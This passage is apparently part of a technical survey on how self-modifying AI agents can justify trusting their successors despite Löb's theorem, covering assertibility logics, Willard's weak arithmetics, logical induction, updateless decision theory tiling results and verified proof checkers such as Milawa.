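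Suppose every agent in a line may act once it has proved in T_κ that the world will be safe for the next κ steps. The parent wants to spend one step building a copy of itself. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is more than 0, the parent knows that its copy will act only on a proof that the world will be safe for κ steps after that. The axiom lets the parent conclude that the world will be safe for κ − 1 of those steps. The parent checks its own step directly, which brings the total to κ, so it may build the copy. The copy may build another by the same reasoning, and the theory never gets weaker.

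Because the theorem holds for every value of κ, an outside observer can conclude that the world is safe for any number of steps, and therefore for ever. Each agent, however, can prove only that the world is safe for κ steps. It cannot prove that its successors after that will reason in a consistent theory.

The usual objection to parametric polymorphism is that, from the agent's own point of view, the line of trustworthy successors is finite. Its defenders answer that no agent ever reaches the end of the line, because none of them can prove anything about the size of κ and each successor starts again with κ steps ahead of it. That is true, and it is enough if the goal is to keep the world safe at every step, but not if the agent has to weigh losses against gains. An agent with T_κ cannot use its guarantee of κ good steps to justify accepting a loss now for a gain at step ten, because it cannot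 prove that κ is at least ten.

Goals such as "the button will eventually be pressed" cause further trouble. In a line of agents that fully trust their successors, each agent can press the button or leave it to the next. The first agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that somebody will eventually press the button, so it can safely leave the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. With parametric polymorphism, the goal would have to be "somebody presses the button within κ steps". Since κ might be 0, the agent has to press the button immediately, which avoids the paradox only by ruling out any delay.

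Fallenstein also developed versions that count down through ordinals instead of numbers. As in the tower of theories, starting at ω lets an agent put off choosing a number, but it still has to choose one. Another attempt let κ be infinite so that the agent could prove that its line never ends. It broke down because the proof subtracted 1 from κ, and ω has no immediate predecessor. (Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a relative of the method, model polymorphism, in a theorem prover.)

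### Weaver's assertibility predicate

In the cases considered so far, the agent needed to move from "T proves A" to A. Weaver lets it move to something slightly weaker, "A is assertible", and then lets it act on that. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a formal proof in any particular system. We can write As(A) for "A is assertible", where A may itself contain As. The main axioms are:

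- A → As(A).
- As(A → B) → (As(A) → As(B)).
- "A and B" is assertible exactly when both A and B are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one of them is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all are.

A further axiom, which Weaver calls the jump axiom, states that all the other axioms are assertible. The logic is intuitionistic for formulas that contain As, so one cannot simply assume "B or not B" for them.

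The system proves the single sentence "everything that this system proves is assertible". The proof shows line by line that each step of a derivation is assertible. The ordinary axioms are assertible by the jump axiom, and the jump axiom is assertible because A → As(A) holds for every A. The rule of inference preserves assertibility because B is assertible whenever A and A → B are. Ordinary theories cannot use this argument to prove their own soundness because they have no truth predicate for all their own sentences.

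The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. The simple selector shows that, for every x, the system proves "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". So each of these sentences is assertible, and by the last axiom on the list the general statement is assertible too. This does not contradict Gödel or Löb, because the system proves only that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent.

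Adding the natural axiom As(A) → A would make the system inconsistent. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". Suppose L. Then L is not assertible. But L → As(L) is an axiom, so L is assertible, which is a contradiction. The system therefore proves "not L". If As(L) → L were also an axiom, "not L" would imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, so the system would prove both L and "not L". Weaver's explanation is that adopting As(A) → A means accepting all justifications as sound at once, including those that use As(A) → A itself.

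A rule that lets one infer A from a proof of As(A) is less dangerous, and Weaver's earlier systems had one. Here it would complicate the soundness result, because if a proof of A used the rule k times, one could conclude only As(…As(A)…), with As applied k + 1 times.

Weaver changes the conditions for acting instead of adding a logical rule. Whenever proving A would allow an action, proving As(A) allows it too. In the button example, when the helper signals that T proves A, the machine concludes As(A) and presses the button. It can also press if it has proved only "A, or T proves A", since each half implies As(A). The machine can act on selector proofs too, because if every A(n) is assertible, so is the statement that A(n) holds for all n.

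Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, nor that one is assertible, nor that it is assertible that one is assertible, and so on. This gives the designers a real guarantee. But all the axioms about As remain true if we interpret every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. So the system cannot prove that any sentence is not assertible, and its proof that its own consistency is assertible does not rule out that every sentence is. If we start from PA plus the negation of Con(PA), which is consistent but unsound, the system even proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The trust comes from the rule about acting, which the designers have to justify from outside the system.

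For the harder case of a successor that acts on its own, Weaver adds names κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, so the theory is consistent, but they cannot satisfy all of them at once. The first agent may act once it has proved that its action makes the goal G assertible κ₁ times over. Its successor must prove that G is assertible κ₂ times over. The first agent knows that whatever its successor proves is assertible, which adds one layer to κ₂ and gives κ₁, so it may build the successor. All the agents in the line reason in the same theory.

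This is close to parametric polymorphism, except that the countdown is in the number of layers. Weaver's theory proves that κ₁ is greater than each particular number, whereas T_κ does not even prove that κ is greater than 0. But κ₁ is no longer an unknown ordinary number, and it is unclear what it means for G to be assertible κ₁ times over. Weaver assumes that the soundness results carry over to this setting, calls the construction nonstandard, and suspects that the problem as posed has no standard solution.

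### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists often describe agents with much simpler logics, which have an operator for "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that" and ignore how the agent came to know or believe it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem causes trouble here too. One can derive it for any such operator if four conditions hold:

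- The language contains self-referential sentences.
- The agent knows B if it knows both A and A → B.
- The agent knows every theorem of the logic.
- If the agent knows A, it knows that it knows A. (Philosophers call this positive introspection.)

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, meets all of these conditions except self-reference, and also has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If self-referential sentences are allowed, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence. The standard logic of belief, KD45, replaces that axiom with a weaker one, that the agent never believes a contradiction. Self-reference still makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent, because the agent believes that it does not believe 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1.

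Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection and proposes two logics in which Löb's theorem is no longer derivable. Their agents have true knowledge and consistent beliefs, but do not always know that they know something. Each logic replaces positive introspection with a weaker axiom. In one, an agent believes A only if its beliefs do not rule out that it knows A; in the other, only if its knowledge does not rule this out. Ahrenbach thinks these axioms suit realistic agents better than the assumption that they are certain of everything they believe.

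For knowledge, however, dropping positive introspection is not enough. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know K. But that is K itself, so K is a theorem of the logic, and the agent knows every theorem. This contradiction, due to Richard Montague and David Kaplan, uses only self-reference, the principle that whatever is known is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the principle and the rule, and Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-reference. Both logics are therefore inconsistent if they include self-referential sentences. The argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

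Positive introspection is also hard to remove from an agent that relies on proof. If "the agent believes A" means "T proves A", positive introspection is T's ability to check its own proofs, and removing it would make T too weak to check a calculation.

### Grounded arithmetic

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL, makes a more radical change to the logic. Ford's lecture *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic* (2026) starts from paradoxes such as the liar, "this statement is false", and Curry's paradox, "if this statement is true then pigs fly". The sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true" and any statement φ in place of "pigs fly". A paracomplete logic allows statements that are neither true nor false, and these paradoxical sentences are natural candidates. Ford's basic rule is that we must show that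 a statement has a truth value before reasoning from the assumption that it is true.

Ford's *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system, RGA, that bases truth on computation. "For every x, φ(x)" is true if RGA's own proof search finds a proof of φ(x) with x left as a variable. It is false if the search refutes φ(n) for some number n. If neither happens, the statement has no truth value.

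RGA proves that sums and products always exist, allows unrestricted self-referential definitions, and can represent every set that a program can list. But it loses part of ordinary reasoning. "B or not B" can fail when B contains quantifiers. We also cannot always prove "if B, then C" by assuming B and deriving C, because B may have no truth value.

Tarski's theorem applies only to classical theories. RGA defines a truth predicate for its entire language, as Ford shows in *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026). Whenever RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula satisfies this predicate. Ford derives the consistency of RGA from results of this kind and has checked them with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL uses classical logic, so anyone who relies on that check still has to trust a classical system.

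The gap between "each" and "all" also remains. For some φ, each of the statements φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on can be proved in RGA, as in PA, but the general statement cannot. In RGA the general statement then has no truth value. Artemov reports that Ford later added a rule called adoption to derive the single sentence that expresses consistency, and that the rule makes the system strictly stronger. Adding the rule is more like Turing's step from one stage to the next than a way to avoid such steps.

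The restriction on "if" is the one that matters most to an agent that wants to approve a successor in advance. The agent needs "if RGA proves φ, then φ" before it knows whether RGA proves φ. The usual method is to assume "RGA proves φ" and derive φ, but RGA permits this only if the assumption has a truth value. For some φ it has none, because otherwise a program could search until it found the truth value, and so decide for every φ whether RGA proves it. No program can do that for a system that can represent every listable set. A parent that reasons in RGA therefore cannot use this method to justify blanket trust in a copy, even though RGA has a truth predicate that classical arithmetic lacks.

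### Willard's theories

Dan Willard kept classical logic and, in a series of papers that began in the 1990s, weakened arithmetic instead. Some weak theories avoid Gödel's theorems because they can express very little. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication and proves or refutes every sentence in its language. It cannot code proofs as numbers, so it cannot express its own consistency. Willard wanted theories that can both express and prove their own consistency.

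Willard's theories use subtraction and division as basic operations, because these never produce a number larger than the ones we start with. The theories can still express multiplication, by treating "x times y is z" as a statement about dividing z by y, and this is enough to code proofs. But they do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every x and y have a product. Some of them do prove that addition is total.

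The difference is that multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. With multiplication, but not with addition alone, a short proof can establish that numbers far larger than its own code exist.

Willard then adds a self-referential axiom stating the theory's own consistency: "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent. Willard proved that his theories remain consistent, roughly as follows. If there were proofs of a contradiction, one of them would have the smallest code, p. That proof could refer only to numbers smaller than p, none of which codes a proof of a contradiction. The new axiom and the other axioms would therefore all be true of the numbers the proof can refer to, and true statements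 do not lead to a contradiction.

Willard showed that these theories can also include every theorem of PA that has universal form, translated into the language of subtraction and division. A parent with such a theory could build a copy with exactly the same axioms and prove that the copy's theory is consistent, so the theory would not get weaker from one generation to the next.

One limitation is that the consistency statement covers only semantic tableau proofs, which break formulas into their parts and never use lemmas. Every ordinary proof has a tableau version, but it can be astronomically longer, and a theory this weak cannot prove that the longer version always exists. For ordinary proofs with lemmas, Robert Solovay extended work by Pavel Pudlák to show that Gödel's theorem applies even to theories that prove little more than that every number has a successor. For tableau proofs, Willard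 found that the theorem applies to nearly all such theories once they prove that any two numbers have a product.

The loss of multiplication also limits what an agent can prove about software. A program that multiplies its two inputs always finishes, but the agent can prove this only for any particular pair of inputs, not for all pairs at once. Most verification of real programs would have to be redone under this restriction.

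Consistency is also less useful here than in PA. A parent that reasons in PA can infer from the consistency of T′ that any sentence of universal form T′ proves is true. The inference works by turning the calculation that refutes a false sentence into a second proof in T′, which may be much longer than the proof the successor already has. A theory that does not prove that large numbers exist cannot in general show that this second proof exists. So for a goal like "never do X", the parent would know that no tableau proof leads its copy to a contradiction, but would still need a separate argument that what the copy proves is true.

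## The view that trust should be a matter of probability

The agents in the previous sections act only on proof. An agent could instead act on probabilities and build a successor once it is confident enough that the successor will do well. It would then have to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot prove or disprove, including statements about its successor's reasoning and its own later beliefs. Ordinary probability theory has no method for doing this, because it gives every theorem probability 1, however hard the theorem is to prove.

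### Where the proof of Löb's theorem stops

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability an agent assigns to φ, and suppose the agent can reason about P. If we replace "T proves φ" with "P(φ) is at least 95%", Löb's theorem becomes the claim that the agent can prove "if P(φ) is at least 95%, then φ" only if it can prove φ.

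The original proof relies on T's ability to check its own proofs. The probabilistic counterpart is the agent's approximate knowledge of its own probabilities. For example, if P(φ) is at least 96%, the agent is almost certain that P(φ) is at least 95%. The gap between the two numbers can be as small as we like, but not zero.

Now let L be a sentence equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 95%, then φ", and suppose that the agent can prove "if P(φ) is at least 95%, then φ". It can then reason as follows:

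1. Suppose that P(L) is at least 96%.
2. Then the agent is almost certain that P(L) is at least 95%.
3. L and "P(L) is at least 95%" together imply φ, so P(φ) is at most slightly below 96%, and therefore at least 95%.
4. By the assumption, φ is true.

This proves "if P(L) is at least 96%, then φ". In the original proof, the corresponding line was equivalent to L, which led to a proof of L and then of φ. Here L also covers the case where P(L) is between 95% and 96%, so L does not follow and the proof stops.

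A direct counterexample also shows that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, and hence that P(0 = 1) is below 95%. So it can prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 95%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would then prove 0 = 1. The corresponding statement about proofs, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", is equivalent to Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove. The counterexample also shows why the gap is necessary: if the agent knew its probabilities exactly, the original proof would work and the agent would be inconsistent.

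This removes an obstacle, but it gives the agent no positive reason to trust a successor. It also matters only if some P has the properties Armstrong assumed.

### Probabilities of statements about probabilities

Researchers at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had just found a suitable P. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists them as Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They add a symbol P to the language of a theory T and look for an assignment of probabilities that is coherent, which means that it gives every theorem of T probability 1 and that P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). They also require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

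if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The P inside the quotation marks is the symbol, and the others refer to the assignment itself.

To see how this handles self-reference, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, the agent would be certain that P(G) is between 0.1 and 0.3, so it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(G) is between 0.3 and 0.5, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. The condition then makes the agent certain that P(G) is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.299 and 0.301, and so on, but the agent remains uncertain which side of 0.3 the value is on, and gives a 30% probability to its being slightly below.

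The agent is therefore certain, for each n, that P(G) is within 1/n of 0.3. But it assigns a probability of at most 70% to the statement that this holds for all n, because that statement implies that P(G) is exactly 0.3 and G is false. So with probabilities too, an agent can be certain of each case without being certain that all of them hold.

The proof that such a P exists uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For each coherent assignment P, consider the coherent assignments Q that give probability 1 to the sentence stating that a < P(φ) < b whenever those inequalities hold. At least one such Q exists, because we can interpret the new symbol as P. Any average of two such assignments is another. Since the inequalities are strict, if P(φ) lies between a and b, it still does after a small enough change. Under these conditions the theorem guarantees that some P is one of its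 own Qs, and this P meets the requirement.

The argument gives no method for calculating P, and no program can calculate P(φ) even to within 1/4 for every φ. Suppose one could. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the program's output for S is below 1/2". If the output is below 1/2, T proves S, because the calculation can be carried out in T, so P(S) is 1 and the output should have been at least 3/4. If the output is 1/2 or more, T refutes S for the same reason, so P(S) is 0 and the output should have been at most 1/4.

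MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the forum post that presented it, objected that the four had not shown that the assignment is definable in the language. The objection seems fair, since the language has a name for P but the proof provides no formula that fixes P's values. The post itself warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version and had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

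### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives a computable version. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day n means the agent gives φ a probability of 75% that day. Each day the agent sees a few more theorems of some theory, such as PA.

A trader is a program that, on each day n, produces a strategy for buying and selling shares in time polynomial in n. The strategy can depend on past and present prices, but it must vary continuously with them. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems that have appeared so far. A logical inductor is a market that no trader exploits.

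For example, suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, although their proofs are very long. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least five cents. Repeating this would bring unlimited profit. So in a logical inductor the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are.

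The algorithm that sets the prices gives every possible trader a budget and then combines them all into one large trader. Every day it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of every share the trader buys and lowers the price of every share it sells, keeping all prices between zero and $1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it cannot gain. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to at most $1 over all days.

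Continuity also handles sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would leave no stable price, but a continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents. The 2013 assignment treats G the same way, except that here a program calculates the prices.

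### Trusting later beliefs

The inductor also comes to trust its own later prices. Leaving out some details, the theorem is

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where "≳" means that any shortfall tends to zero as the days pass. If we ask the inductor how likely φ is, supposing that it will later give φ more than 95%, the answer will be about 95% or higher, even if it finds φ unlikely now. "Later" can mean day 2ⁿ for a question on day n. By then the inductor will have done far more calculation than it can do today, so it trusts conclusions that it has no means of predicting. This is what the Vingean principle demands of a parent and its successor.

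The theorem replaces the soundness schema. It lets the agent be as confident in φ now as it expects to be later, though it does not let the agent infer φ from that later confidence. Let φ be the paradoxical sentence "on day 2ⁿ the price of φ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor would be wrong to trust that price. The exact theorem therefore uses a condition that fades in gradually around p instead of the sharp condition "above p". The inductor can still disagree with its later self about such a sentence if we tell it the exact later price.

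All this concerns one inductor at different times. For a successor with axioms of its own, another theorem is more useful. Let T′ be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function. Then the price on day n of the sentence

no proof of a contradiction in T′ has f(n) or fewer symbols

approaches $1. T′ may be much stronger than the theory whose theorems the inductor sees. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that sees only theorems of PA becomes confident that ZFC produces no contradiction within f(n) symbols, even if f grows so fast that nobody could ever search through all those proofs. The reason is the one given above for theorems with long proofs. Each of these sentences reports the outcome of a finite search, so PA can prove it by carrying out the search. A trader only has to write down the definition of f, not calculate f(n).

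This confidence is useful for a goal like "never do X". If a successor proved in T′ that it would never do X but then did X at step k, T′ would contain a contradiction whose length depends on k. A parent confident that T′ has no contradiction of that length can be just as confident that the successor will not do X in its first k steps. No agent in the earlier sections could conclude this much about a successor with axioms stronger than its own.

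But the theorem is about consistency, not soundness, so the inductor also comes to trust consistent but unsound theories, such as PA plus the negation of Con(PA), up to any computable bound. It never becomes certain of PA's unbounded consistency. The limiting price of Con(PA) lies strictly between zero and $1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a very crude method would also satisfy the theorem: assume that every theory is consistent until a contradiction is found. Unlike that method, their inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write out a series of theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor learns to assign, by day n, a probability close to 1 that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if its shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. The inductor therefore eventually learns to reject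 the successors proposed by a faulty method if that method keeps proposing inconsistent ones, but it is not guaranteed to reject an isolated bad proposal.

### What "in the limit" leaves open

None of these theorems constrains the prices on a particular day. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, the result is still a logical inductor. This is because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad prices, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

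No program can calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the price stays within 1/4 of its limit. If one could, we could calculate the limiting prices to within 1/4 by running the inductor until that day. But the limiting prices give every theorem $1 and every refutable sentence $0, so the argument about the sentence S applies to them too, and no program can calculate them to within 1/4.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their convergence bounds are poor, and call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. For approving a successor, the lack of a deadline for convergence is a bigger problem than the slowness. The parent has to decide on a particular day, and if it approves a bad successor, it may have no later chance to correct its prices.

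### Agents that do not want to change themselves

Whether an agent approves a successor depends on more than its beliefs. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility, and say that such an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance to modify that version, it would not prefer to do so.

Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But an agent that updates on seeing heads has nothing to gain by paying, so before the toss it would like to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned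 anything.

In the later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. The tiling theorem for this version needs one assumption, that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to and then behaves as the rewired robot would. Fairness implies that both policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because the agent makes every decision in advance in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

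In UDT 1.0 the agent chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, and this can leave it with a worse result than it could have had. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and it would then gain by rewriting itself to press green. The first theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that the agent never settles for a worse result in this way. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

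Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions that make the agent reason about its own decision procedure:

- A self-modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and cannot trigger further modifications.
- Fixing that response is worth the same as pretending to, given that the agent would respond in that way anyway.
- The agent expects that leaving the response to its own later maximisation is worth at least as much as the best specific response.
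- The response that looks best on its own is also the best in combination with the agent's present action.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, although it need not know what it will do.

The proof combines these assumptions. Modifying itself to ensure a certain response is worth no more to the agent than the best response it could ensure. By the third and fourth assumptions, that best response is worth no more than whatever the agent will later choose by maximising. The agent already knows it will choose this way, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

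The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which Demski and colleagues themselves criticise. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption also allows the agent to overestimate its later choices, so an agent that overrates its own judgement will be just as content to leave itself unchanged as one with good judgement. The theorem shows that the agent's design is stable as judged by the agent itself, but a parent that wants well-founded confidence also needs to know that its estimates are accurate.

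### Attempts with logical inductors

Logical inductors seem well suited to supplying accurate estimates, and researchers have tried several times to build an agent around one. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts, lists two attempts from around 2018 by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. In one result, an agent chooses between two actions each day and considers handing its next k choices to another program. In the limit, it expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself.

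The result holds only for programs that take no input from the world or from the inductor's prices, because the proof requires the inductor to work out in advance what the program will do. It therefore doesn't cover a successor cleverer than the agent. The number k also has to stay fixed, because each extra day adds another approximate equality to the proof, and if the number of equalities keeps growing, there may never be a day on which all of them hold closely enough. An agent also gets no evidence about actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is usually one of these.

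Demski and colleagues describe other difficulties in combining logical induction with UDT. UDT evaluates actions using the agent's earliest beliefs, but an inductor's earliest probabilities are close to arbitrary. UDT also needs probabilities for everything the agent might observe. An inductor's observations include what it learns by thinking, so each observation has to include its whole list of probabilities. A sentence stating that list is much longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat found a way to extend the probabilities to these sentences so that each day's change in probabilities counts as an ordinary update on evidence. Neither this nor an earlier version of UDT for logical inductors, by Martín Soto and Demski, has yet yielded a tiling theorem.

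A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about later maximisation. It first shows that errors do not build up in the proof. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by some amount, its preference for a self-modification can exceed zero by at most that amount. It then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards, and proves that the average error tends to zero.

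The agent's average error can tend to zero even if it makes a serious mistake on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The proof also assumes that the value of each combination of actions stays the same from round to round. It requires either a condition on how the agent's choices depend on each other or an agent that keeps trying every combination, which is impossible if there is only one decision. (The agent need not try out irreversible modifications, because it can test the corresponding pretences.) Finally, the modified agent has to use the same inductor as the original. The follow-up leaves open what happens when a successor has its own inductor with different prices, which is the case that matters most for a parent that builds a new program.

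### Heuristic estimators

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the informal arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so we expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. This grows without limit, which suggests there are infinitely many pairs. The same argument suggests infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even.

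They want a program that evaluates such arguments as a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and one proof, and if the proof is invalid, its output gives no indication of whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments, and always return a best guess, which further arguments could change. Its estimates should stay within any bounds that have been proved, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change them. It should treat two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all these properties.

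A parent with such an estimator could judge its successor from the start by the best arguments available, without a proof and without waiting for prices to converge. Each new argument about the successor could change the parent's estimate.

However, the estimator's probabilities would not account for connections that nobody has pointed out, as the pairs x and x + 1 show. Suppose a parent has two programs check its successor, and each misses one flaw in a hundred. The estimator would treat them as independent and put the chance that both miss a given flaw at one in ten thousand. If one program is a copy of the other, the true chance is one in a hundred, and the estimator would revise its figure only after somebody gave it an argument that mentioned the copying.

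## What proof checkers that verify other proof checkers must assume

A proof checker is about the easiest successor to verify because it is a fixed program, sometimes only a few hundred lines long, with an exact specification. It must accept a formal proof if and only if every step follows the rules. Several groups have used a checker to verify another checker or itself, so we can see what they proved and what they had to assume.

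*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) divides the problem of trusting a checker into three parts. The logic must be sound, the source code must follow the logic's rules, and the computer must run the code correctly. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit only the first part.

### Milawa

Milawa is a theorem prover that Jared Davis built around a 1,700-line Lisp kernel. The kernel starts with a simple checker, Level 1, for a logic of recursive functions. This logic allows induction up to the ordinal ε₀, the limit of the towers of powers of ω in the argument about Goodstein sequences.

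Level 1 accepts only proofs written in the logic's most basic rules. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", for example, a proof first introduces "not A, or A" and then combines the two lines by another rule. Such proofs soon become too large to store.

The kernel therefore has a command that replaces the current checker with a new one. Before using it, one has to prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim, which is roughly:

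if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then there is a Level 1 proof of φ.

Level 2 adds 26 rules, one of which derives "B or A" directly from "A or B". For each new rule, Davis wrote a function that produces the corresponding Level 1 steps, and proved that its output is always a valid Level 1 proof of the right formula. The proofs needed to install Level 2 fill 1.7 gigabytes. Level 2 then checks the fidelity claim for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which can run a series of proof-search methods as a single step.

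Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult theorem. Its Level 2 proof occupies 8.3 billion memory cells and takes almost nine hours to check, while its Level 11 proof occupies 27 million cells and takes less than three minutes. They could not construct a Level 1 proof, even with 25 gigabytes of memory.

Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of verification, because the fidelity claim only compares two programs. It does not imply that the formulas Level 1 accepts are true, or even consistent. If Milawa's logic were inconsistent, Level 1 would accept a proof of every formula, and the fidelity claim would be true of any new checker. (On Milawa's project page, Davis calls the later checkers "sound", meaning that they accept only formulas that the first one accepts.) The checkers also don't have to get weaker from one level to the next, and the series could continue forever.

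So Milawa proves that its successors accept only what follows from its own axioms, but it does not prove those axioms sound. When the Level 11 checker accepts φ, the logic can prove only that a Level 1 proof of φ exists, and the machine with the button was stuck at the same point. Davis programmed Milawa's kernel to add φ to its list of theorems anyway, a step taken outside the logic. This is like changing the machine's rule so that a proof of "T proves A" permits it to press the button.

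A kernel can safely switch to a checker it has proved faithful only if its theory meets a condition stronger than consistency. Suppose the kernel used PA plus the negation of Con(PA), which is consistent but proves that every formula has a proof. It would then prove the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepts anything, and after switching to that checker it would list 0 = 1 as a theorem. The designers therefore have to assume that their theory never proves that a proof exists when there is none. If that is true, switching checkers adds no new theorems.

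The verified checker must also be the one that runs. The fidelity claim is about a function defined in Milawa's logic, but the computer runs a compiled Lisp program. The kernel makes the two correspond by creating both from the same definition.

### Verifying Milawa from outside

Davis and Myreen then used a different theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound. HOL4 implements higher-order logic (HOL), which has variables for functions, for functions of functions, and so on. HOL is much stronger than Milawa's logic, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof. To justify Milawa's induction rule, Davis and Myreen had to use induction up to ε₀ in HOL4, so the proof would not persuade anyone who doubted that principle.

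They then verified the kernel's source code and Jitawa, the program of about 8,200 machine instructions that runs it. The final theorem states that the kernel, running on Jitawa, either prints only true formulas or stops with an error message. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, but Jitawa completed the whole series of switches up to Level 11, which took five days.

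We must still trust HOL4, its logic, a mathematical model of the processor, and a small C program that allocates memory and handles input and output. The real processor must also behave like the model.

The work uncovered two minor bugs in a kernel that Davis had written to be obviously correct and that many careful people had read. One let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists as axioms. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false formula from either bug.

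### HOL Light and Candle

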